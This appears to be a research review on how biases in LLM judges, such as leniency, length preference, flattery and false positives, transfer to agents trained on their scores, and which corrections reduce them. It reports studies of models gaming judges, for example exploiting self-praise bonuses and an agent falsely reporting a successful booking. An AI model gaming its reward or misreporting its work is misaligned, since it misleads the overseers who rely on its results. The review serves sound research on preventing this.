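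With J at 0.3, accepting failures did more harm than rejecting successes. The difference in J/σ may be why. For a model that solves 12.8% of problems, J/σ is about 0.7 for the judge that accepts failures and about 1.6 for the one that rejects successes. The second judge's rewards are rare but always deserved, so they stand out more. Once the model succeeds most of the time, the same calculation favours the judge that never rejects a success. The paper's long-run analysis also finds faster learning without false rejections. The paper presents the experimental result as support for that analysis, but the analysis doesn't explain it.

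These random flips depended only on whether the program worked, so the model couldn't learn a style that triggered them. A systematic error, however, can change J during training. In the example with confident failures, the judge starts with a J of 0.66, which looks safe. At a k of 50, nearly all the remaining failures are confident, and J has fallen to −0.05. Measuring the judge's error rates only once, before training, would miss this drop.

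### Rewards for the wrong behaviour in games

False positives also caused trouble in older systems that used vision-language models to reward agents in games. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested such rewards in three environments: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game; Minigrid, where the agent must follow a sequence of instructions on a grid; and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The model converted the agent's behaviour and an instruction into lists of numbers, and gave higher rewards when the lists were more similar.

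This method is cruder than asking a language model for a verdict. It can confuse "take the red pill" with "take the blue pill", and it often rewards an agent that does only half of a task or does the steps in the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

The table shows scores for one of the two reward models the researchers tested. "Novelty" is a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and involves no judge. BiMI is the paper's proposed correction.

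| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Vision-language model | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Vision-language model with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Vision-language model with BiMI, plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Without a correction, the vision-language reward was worse than no extra reward in all three environments. BiMI gives a reward once per instruction, and only if the similarity passes a strict threshold. It also gives a smaller reward for an instruction that the agent's recent behaviour has triggered often, since frequent rewards are a sign of false positives. BiMI combined with novelty gave the best result in Montezuma's Revenge by a wide margin. BiMI didn't help in Crafter, where every agent with a vision-language reward did worse than one without it.

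Huang and colleagues made two flawed versions of a perfect detector of completed subtasks. One left out some deserved rewards (false negatives), and the other added small rewards in the wrong places (false positives). The false positives did more damage. The comparison is approximate, because the first version removed rewards from a percentage of the rewarded places, while the second added rewards to a percentage of the whole map, which probably produced more errors. Still, the result agrees with Rad and colleagues' finding, and success was rare at the start of both experiments.

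### Biases that researchers added to a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to trace an agent's new habit to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each response against a list of criteria, and a second added 0.5 if the response had a particular feature. The four features were specific words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in eight runs, using each feature once with health questions and once with instruction-following tasks.

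The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step at which this became visible. The *odds ratio* is the odds that a good response had the feature divided by the odds that a poor one did, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
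| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health | Fixed format | – | Not seen |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Blessings | – | Not seen |

Within each task, the model took longer to exploit a feature that was more common in poor responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that early training reinforces a feature if it happens to accompany good work and discourages it otherwise. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but a developer who stopped at step 400 would have concluded that the bonus for self-praise was harmless. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time.

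Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because the model had trouble producing it. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format spread.

Rewarding these habits can also leave an agent worse than it was before training. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise, even though its reward included a full score for quality throughout.

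### Leniency measured in the judge and in the trained model

Training with a bonus added to the score shows that a model can learn a judge's bias, but real biases may be weaker or less regular. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured a real bias, the tendency to credit responses for meeting criteria they don't meet. They compared judges with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel's majority denied in 10% of its judgments on medical responses and 20% on science responses. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were about 5% and 6%.

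The researchers then trained a Qwen2.5 model on each judge's scores. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Part of the rise could have happened without the model learning to exploit the judge. The model meets the easy criteria early in training, so wrong credits would later make up more of what is left. But that should also have raised the share with the stricter judge. Results on a separate health benchmark support the explanation that the model learned to exploit the judge. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained on gpt-oss-120b's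 scores was still improving at the end.

Training mostly produced more of the errors that the judge already made, and the mix of error types hardly changed. The most common error was giving full credit to a response that met only one of two requirements. Testing a judge before training will therefore probably reveal the kinds of error an agent will exploit, even if their rates change. However, the experiment used written answers, and an agent that acts in an environment may find kinds of failure that a test set doesn't contain.

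Even after training with a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the original model when it assessed the responses without a list of criteria. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. This seems to come from criteria that mostly reward including things, so not every fault that appears after training should be attributed to the judge.

### Length, flattery and overconfidence

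Training on preferences often makes a model's answers longer, and how much longer depends partly on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues trained copies of one Qwen3 model on the same medical questions and criteria, changing only the judge. Before training, 4% of replies reached a 4,000-character limit. Afterwards, the share was 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% with gpt-oss-120b. Adding a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's scores cut the share to 0.2%, and the trained model's benchmark score rose slightly, so the extra text had not made the answers better.

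The judge must have caused most of the difference in answer length between these runs, but the researchers didn't measure how much each judge preferred long answers, so the effect can't be tied to a measured bias. The results also complicate the choice of a judge, because gpt-oss-120b was much harder to exploit than the other judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, yet here the agent trained on its scores wrote the longest answers.

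The evidence on flattery links scores to behaviour more closely. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the responses with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

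They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased flattery on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This kind of selection applies pressure similar to training, although it doesn't change the model that wrote the responses. The one model in the comparison that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

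Shapira and colleagues show that when this pressure is strong, a habit with a lower average reward can still spread if it occasionally earns an extremely high one. A developer who compares only the average scores of cautious and risky behaviour, for example, could be wrong about which will spread.

The evidence that overconfidence passes from judge to agent is weaker than the evidence for length or flattery. The closest example is Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which a model learned to praise its own work, but the researchers had added the bonus for self-praise themselves. Praising a response is also different from overstating the probability that it is correct.

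### What weakens transmission

Mixing in a true reward can stop an agent from preferring failure. In the earlier example, the judge accepts confident failures 5 percentage points more often than successes. If a reliable automatic check supplied 5% of the reward, successes would earn slightly more than confident failures, and training would favour the successes at any value of k.

A true reward helps much less with habits that don't prevent success. An agent can praise itself or choose the safer of two acceptable options, still complete the task, and receive the same reward. This is probably why the bonuses in Wang and colleagues' experiment had such large effects. For the same reason, a check on task completion may do little to counter a judge's risk aversion or preference for a certain framing. The check also has to be sound. The one in Klissarov and colleagues' NetHack experiment was not,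 because it rewarded agents for hallucinating the oracle.

Penalizing the agent for drifting from its starting policy also reduces how much of the judge's bias reaches it. In Rad and colleagues' model, this penalty makes the failure rate settle between its starting level and 100% if the judge is misleading, and between zero and its starting level if the judge is informative. The penalty therefore limits useful learning too. Rad and colleagues ran their experiments without it, so their results don't show how well it works.

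The best limit depends on the bias. In the example with confident failures, the success rate is highest when k is about 7, but finding that value requires some measure of success other than the judge's scores.

### Cognitive biases remain untested

No published experiment appears to have measured a cognitive bias such as framing, anchoring or omission bias in a judge, trained an agent on that judge's scores, and then tested the agent for the same bias. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) already raises the concern, listing acquiescence, risk aversion and primacy among the human biases that could influence the ratings used in training.

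*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It fine-tunes a language model on preference data designed to elicit cognitive biases, giving less weight to comparisons that another model rates as likely to be biased. The fine-tuned model more often picks the unbiased of two responses. However, the biases are in the preference data rather than in a judge's scores, and the trained system is a language model choosing between texts rather than an agent.

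In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on 50 answers that a GPT-4o judge had scored highly despite a bias such as needless length. The same judge then gave this model 8.46 out of 10 and a copy trained on clean answers 8.86. A second judge slightly preferred the model trained on biased answers (8.57 against 8.51). These scores don't show whether the model picked up the biases.

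### The agent may have had the bias already

A judge and an agent trained on its scores can have the same bias without one having caused the other. Many agents are themselves language models, and Itzhak and colleagues found that a model's biases depend more on its pretraining than on its instruction data. A judge and an agent built on the same pretrained model may well share biases before the agent is trained on the judge's scores, so researchers have to test the agent before training as well as after.

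An agent also may not have human-like biases before training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven recent models for six biases. Anchoring matched the human direction, but four of the other five biases went the opposite way in every model. A judge with a human-like bias could move an agent that starts with the reverse bias closer to neutral, and a test run only after training might find no bias.

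Comparing an agent's bias before and after training isn't enough to show how much of it came from the judge, because training can change a bias for other reasons. Itzhak and colleagues measured the *certainty effect*, a preference for sure outcomes, before and after instruction tuning. It rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 and fell from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo, although no judge had scored either model's answers.

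A fair test would need a second copy of the agent, trained on the same tasks but with an unbiased check in place of the judge. Each version would need several training runs, because bias scores also vary by chance. Suppose an agent takes the sure option in 50% of tests before training, 65% after training on the judge's scores and 60% after training with the check. The agent trained on the judge's scores became 15 percentage points more likely to take the sure option, but only 5 of those points would be due to the judge.

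The measured effect also depends on the agent's initial behaviour. An agent that already takes the sure option 95% of the time can become at most 5 percentage points more cautious, and it gambles so rarely that training has few gambles to discourage. Its behaviour would hardly change even if the judge strongly favoured caution. An agent that starts with no preference, or with a preference for gambles, would show the judge's influence much more clearly.

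## Which corrections reduce a judge's bias before training?

A developer who expects an agent to exploit a judge's errors can try to remove those errors before training the agent. The developer can change the question the judge answers, the way a program reads the answer, the criteria in the prompt, or the judge's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during the judge's own training.

Many corrections make a judge stricter without necessarily making it better at telling successes from failures. A stricter judge rejects more failures but also more successes. Rad and colleagues' J, the share of successes a judge accepts minus the share of failures it accepts, helps distinguish improvement from added strictness. If a correction lowers both shares by the same number of percentage points, J doesn't change.

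### Describing success before seeing the attempt

Andrade and colleagues propose *Self-Grounded Verification* as a remedy for agreement bias. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task. For the phone case, the description might mention sorting by price. The model then reads the whole trajectory alongside its description and gives a verdict. Because the model writes the description before it sees the agent's attempt, the attempt can't influence the standard used to judge it.

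The table gives results for the web and desktop trajectories described earlier, without and then with the correction.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures detected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% | 0.36 → 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 44% → 54% | 0.36 → 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% | 0.49 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% | 0.54 → 0.65 |
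| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% | 0.64 → 0.72 |

The paper's headline gains, 25 points in failure detection and 14 in accuracy, both come from GPT-4.1 Mini. Other judges gained less, but J rose in all 14 configurations tested, so the correction does more than make judges stricter.

Some of the lost successes are debatable. For example, if an agent is told to buy the cheapest product and buys the first search result, the checking scripts accept the attempt as long as that product happens to be the cheapest. A judge that is shown the description rejects it because the agent never compared prices. A developer may well prefer the judge's verdict, since the same shortcut will fail whenever the first result isn't the cheapest.

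More computation alone did much less. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 47% of failures with an ordinary prompt, 48% with a majority vote over eight verdicts, and 44% with web search. Voting fails because the judge tends to repeat the same mistake. Extended reasoning raised detection to 55%, still well below the 71% with Self-Grounded Verification.

The correction also made the false positive rate depend less on which agent was being judged. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the gap between the strongest agent and the two weaker ones fell from 16 points to between 6 and 8. The corrected judge accepted 29% of the strongest agent's failures and 21% to 23% of the others'. This could change which policy earns more reward. In the earlier example, an agent that succeeded 30% of the time earned slightly more than one that succeeded 50% of the time, because its failures were more convincing.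 At the corrected judge's error rates, the first agent would earn less than the second (0.46 against 0.49).

Writing the description takes one extra model call, which can go to a cheap model. When a weaker model wrote the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash still detected 69% of failures. Using three descriptions, each from a different model family, raised detection to 76% but lowered the share of successes accepted from 84% to 82%. Since the description depends only on the task and the opening screen, a training system could probably generate it once and reuse it for every attempt in a group.

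### Asking twice

Order swapping is the standard remedy for position bias. The judge compares two attempts in both orders, and the developer either averages the verdicts or counts a win only if both agree. How much this helps depends on the judge. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges by moving the better of two answers from first place to second. Qwen3-8B then misjudged 46% of the pairs it had previously judged correctly, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-R1.

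Judging each pair again with the answers swapped turns contradictory verdicts into a tie, which removes the order bias but doesn't recover the right answer. It also doubles the number of calls, from 28 to 56 when comparing eight attempts with one another. For judges that order barely affects, like the 2026 ones in Lukassen and colleagues' audit, a random order may be enough, and it needs no extra calls. Neither method helps with a preference for long or cheerful answers, because changing the order doesn't change an answer's length or tone.

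A developer can correct for the wording of a success question in the same way, by asking the judge both "Did the agent succeed?" and "Did the agent fail?" and averaging the reward from a "yes" to the first with the reward from a "no" to the second. In the earlier example, a judge that favours the word "yes" gives average rewards of 0.60 and 0.40 under the two questions, and their mean is the unbiased 0.50. Averaging also cancels a preference for "no" or for the first answer listed.

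A preference for favourable verdicts gives 0.60 both times, so averaging does not remove it. This is a serious gap because agreement bias looks like this kind of preference. Averaging can also leave nothing to learn from, because a judge that answers "no" to both questions would give every trajectory 0.5. Four models mostly answered this way when asked about using tools.

### Requiring a higher probability

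A success detector's probability for "yes" contains more information than its one-word answer, and a developer can set the threshold for accepting a "yes" above 50%. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for a robot arm that stacks blocks, scoops snacks and draws circles. The robot practised partly inside a *world model*, which generates video of what would happen after each action. A vision-language judge selected the simulated attempts it judged successful, and the robot's policy learned to imitate them.

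On 40 trajectories that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes when it answered "yes" or "no" directly. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, and they report that this substantially reduced false positives. Because the sample had only 18 failures, the judge's original false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 66%.

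A higher threshold adds no computation, but it can't recover successes that the judge was already rejecting, and it may lead to more of them being rejected. Guo and colleagues could tolerate these losses because the world model generated 500 attempts per task and a rejected attempt was simply left out of the training data.

Thresholds work only if the judge's confidence varies. When Andrade and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to state its confidence, it rated 74% of trajectories in the top tenth of the range. Rescaling those numbers to match known outcomes raised failure detection only from 37% to 40%. They got better results by having the model judge each trajectory eight times and using the share of favourable verdicts as the probability. They fitted the rescaling and the threshold on 605 labelled trajectories and tested them on the rest.

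| Correction | Successes accepted | Failures detected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 41% | 0.33 |
| Fitted probability and threshold | 77% | 68% | 0.45 |
| Self-Grounded Verification | 84% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Both | 79% | 78% | 0.57 |

The fitted threshold helped, but less than Self-Grounded Verification with a single verdict, and it needed hundreds of labels and eight judgments per trajectory. Adding the threshold to Self-Grounded Verification mostly made the judge detect more failures but accept fewer successes. Setting the threshold at 0.5 instead of fitting it cut failure detection from 68% to 57%.

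The earlier remedy for ties averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. It uses the same kind of information, and the average will be wrong if the judge puts nearly all its probability on the wrong score.

### Rewriting the criteria from known outcomes

Criteria written by hand can make a judge stricter without making it better at telling success from failure. On the web tasks, Andrade and colleagues tried an earlier judge whose prompt explains what counts as success for each type of task. It detected more failures (53% instead of 47%) but accepted fewer successes (83% instead of 90%), so J was about the same. The comparison is confounded because that judge saw only the last screenshot.

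Quinn and colleagues derive the criteria from trajectories whose outcomes are known. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a generic rubric and has the judge score a batch of trajectories. A model then reads the trajectories the judge got wrong and their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. After several rounds, the developer keeps the version whose scores best match a separate set of known outcomes and stops changing it.

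For customer-service agents, this took 111 labelled trajectories and 208 judging calls. The final rubric's criteria included whether the agent had verified the order and whether it had fulfilled the request with the user's explicit confirmation. On 52 failed trajectories in the test set, false positives fell by a third, from 9 to 6, although the paper describes the drop as roughly half. The difference between the rubrics could be due to chance.

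The three extra catches are sensible. In one, the agent told the customer that a booking had succeeded after the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up. The judge was still poor overall. It accepted only 2 of 10 successful trajectories under either rubric, and J rose only from 0.03 to 0.08. An agent would learn very slowly from such verdicts. On shopping tasks, the new rubric reduced false positives only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The judge and the agents ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger judge might use the criteria better.

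The method's main advantage is that people can read and edit the rewritten rubric. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt instead of rewriting the rubric made the judge much more lenient, with 17 false positives. But an agent can learn to satisfy a rubric's criteria one by one. If one criterion is the user's confirmation, asking for it may be easier than making the change the user wanted.

Written criteria seem to help most when there are definite rules to apply. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested how well small Qwen 3 models judge pairs of answers. On safety questions, detailed criteria raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 95%, while letting it reason first raised it only to 88%. On reasoning questions, the criteria barely helped, but letting it reason first raised accuracy from 77% to 96%.

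### Changing the judge itself

Qwen 3 models have a switch for reasoning at length before they answer, so Jayarao and colleagues could compare the two modes without training anything. For the largest of their three models, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used more than eight times as much computation. With reasoning, the judge also kept its verdict more often, 91% of the time instead of 83% when the two answers swapped places, and 83% instead of 74% when a model had padded the worse answer.

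Reasoning doesn't always help, though. It didn't reduce anchoring in GPT-4.1's scores, and in moral dilemmas it replaced some of the omission bias with action bias. The smallest Qwen 3 model stayed below chance on hard comparisons with or without reasoning.

A developer can also train the judge to resist particular cues. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of good and bad answers and had GPT-4o write more bad answers. Each new answer had a subtle error and a tempting feature such as confident wording, citations or attractive formatting. They then trained the judge to keep preferring the good answer. Other training pairs contained a claim that most people preferred the bad answer, or put the answers in a different order.

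The table compares judges with and without this extra data. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the researchers added a biasing cue to the test.

| Judge and training | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, ordinary training | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, training against bias | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
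| Llama 3.1 reward model, ordinary training | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 reward model, training against bias | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

Zhou and colleagues say the trained judges learned to discount the cues, but the accuracy figures suggest that the judges may have learned to penalize them. A judge that ignored a cue should do equally well with and without it, but these judges did better with it. In most of the tests, the cue appears in the worse answer or favours it, so a judge that penalized a cue such as confident wording would score higher than one that ignored it. The rewriting may also have raised accuracy by making the bad answers easier to spot. Putting the cue in the better answer would help separate the two explanations.

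If a correction goes too far and gives a judge the opposite bias, an agent trained on that judge could learn to hedge correct reports or leave out useful sources. Judges can also have this opposite bias without special training. In Lukassen and colleagues' audit, the 2026 judges marked down better answers that had an emotional tone or a fake citation.

Training the Llama reward model against bias lowered its agreement with the correct answers from 60.6% to 56.6% on one general benchmark and raised it from 67.3% to 70.1% on another. A small proportion of biased pairs seems to be enough. Training the Qwen judge on one biased pair for every four ordinary ones cut the share of correct verdicts it lost by almost half. Training it on equal numbers of each gave no further improvement and lowered agreement on one benchmark from 61.6% to 53.2%.

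*FairJudge* trains a judge first to apply explicit criteria, then to prefer verdicts that don't depend on order, length or formatting, and finally to give the same verdict whether it scores answers separately or together. Agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% for the original model to 76.8%. Without the second stage, which targets bias, agreement was only about one point lower. Consistency between separate and joint scoring rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so the two still disagreed in about a third of cases after training. Showing the judge several outcomes at once is a more direct way to get the benefits of joint scoring, and it made models' ratings of money nearly proportional to the amount.

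The time a judge spends writing out its reasoning can add more to an agent's training budget than training the judge, which happens only once. FairJudge took about 17 minutes to judge 1,000 items with written reasoning and 79 seconds without it. The paper reports that quality fell only marginally without the reasoning, but the loss may be larger for biases that reasoning helps to resist.

All of these training experiments used single answers rather than trajectories. The twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues cover include length, flattery and majority opinion, but not gain and loss framing, risk aversion or omission bias. A judge could therefore pass all their tests and still give low scores to sensible risks that turned out badly.

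### How strict should a judge be?

The right balance depends on how training uses the verdicts. If the agent imitates every attempt that passes, the most important measure is the share of passing attempts that are real successes. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the error rates in the table of thresholds imply that only 28% of the attempts the uncorrected judge passes are successes. Self-Grounded Verification raises the share to 42%, and adding the fitted threshold raises it to 47%. Even with the best of these judges, the agent would imitate more failures than successes, which is a good reason to make the judge stricter still if attempts are easy to generate.

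In group-relative training, a wrongly rejected success stays in the data with the same low score as a failure, so training may discourage it. The earlier comparison of judges with the same J showed that rejecting successes slows learning less than accepting failures while successes are rare, but more once they are common. A threshold that works well at the start of training may therefore be too high by the end.

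A stricter judge can also lead training to favor the remaining loopholes more. Suppose a correction catches most false claims of success but misses one rare kind of failure. This failure makes up 0.1% of attempts before training, and the judge accepts it 95% of the time. Real successes make up 20% of attempts. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the failure's growth relative to successes depends on how much more reward it earns than they do. If k, which measures how far training can move the policy, is 50 and the judge accepts 90% of successes, the rare failures end up 6% as common as successes. If the correction lowers the acceptance rate for successes to 85%, they end up 74% as common. The correction may still be worth making because it removes a much more common kind of failure, but even a small drop in the acceptance rate for successes matters.

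The errors that remain after Andrade and colleagues' correction suggest what such a loophole might be. Most come from misreading images. In one task, the agent had to count the red keys in a picture and post a comment. The judge detected that the agent hadn't submitted the comment, but missed that it had miscounted the keys and written in the wrong place. A description of success can't help a judge that misreads the image, and an agent could learn to fail in ways that are hard for the judge to detect.

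### From better judges to better agents

Self-Grounded Verification has the best evidence of helping agents, but the agents received its verdicts as feedback while they worked and didn't train on them. On VisualWebArena, the judge checked the work when the agent said it had finished, and sent the agent back with written comments if the task looked incomplete. On OSWorld, it checked every five steps. In robomimic, a robot simulator, it could make the robot replan its next movements while the robot was hanging up a tool.

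| Share of tasks completed | Agent alone | With ordinary judge | With Self-Grounded Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| robomimic | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The robomimic figures come from 50 attempts per condition, so the rise from 24% to 32% is a difference of four attempts and could be chance. The web result is more reliable because it comes from 910 tasks and three runs. In that test, the whole system used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times with the ordinary judge.

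In a second experiment on VisualWebArena, the agent wrote a reflection after each attempt, based on the judge's verdict, and read it before trying again. Success rates rose by up to 21 points with the true verdicts, by up to 10 with the corrected judge, and hardly at all with the ordinary one. The ordinary judge marked about half of the failures as successes, which gave the agent nothing to correct after those attempts.

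Guo and colleagues trained their robot on a corrected judge's verdicts. Its average success rate rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds, compared with 75.2% for a robot that imitated only its successful real-world attempts. But the robot trained on the judge's verdicts also had hundreds of simulated attempts to learn from, and the experiment had no version without the 0.8 threshold, so the threshold's contribution is unknown. The older game experiments with BiMI isolate a correction's effect better, and the correction helped agents in two of the three environments.

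Results from feedback are also a poor guide to how the same judge would perform as a source of rewards, because a wrong rejection does much less harm as feedback. With Self-Grounded Verification, the judge wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of the web tasks. In nearly all of those cases the agent did some extra checking and still succeeded, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. In one of the failures, the user would have accepted an answer for either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest option across both, and the agent ran out of steps while looking for it. In training, the agent would have no chance to respond to the objection, and each wrong rejection would count as a reward of zero.
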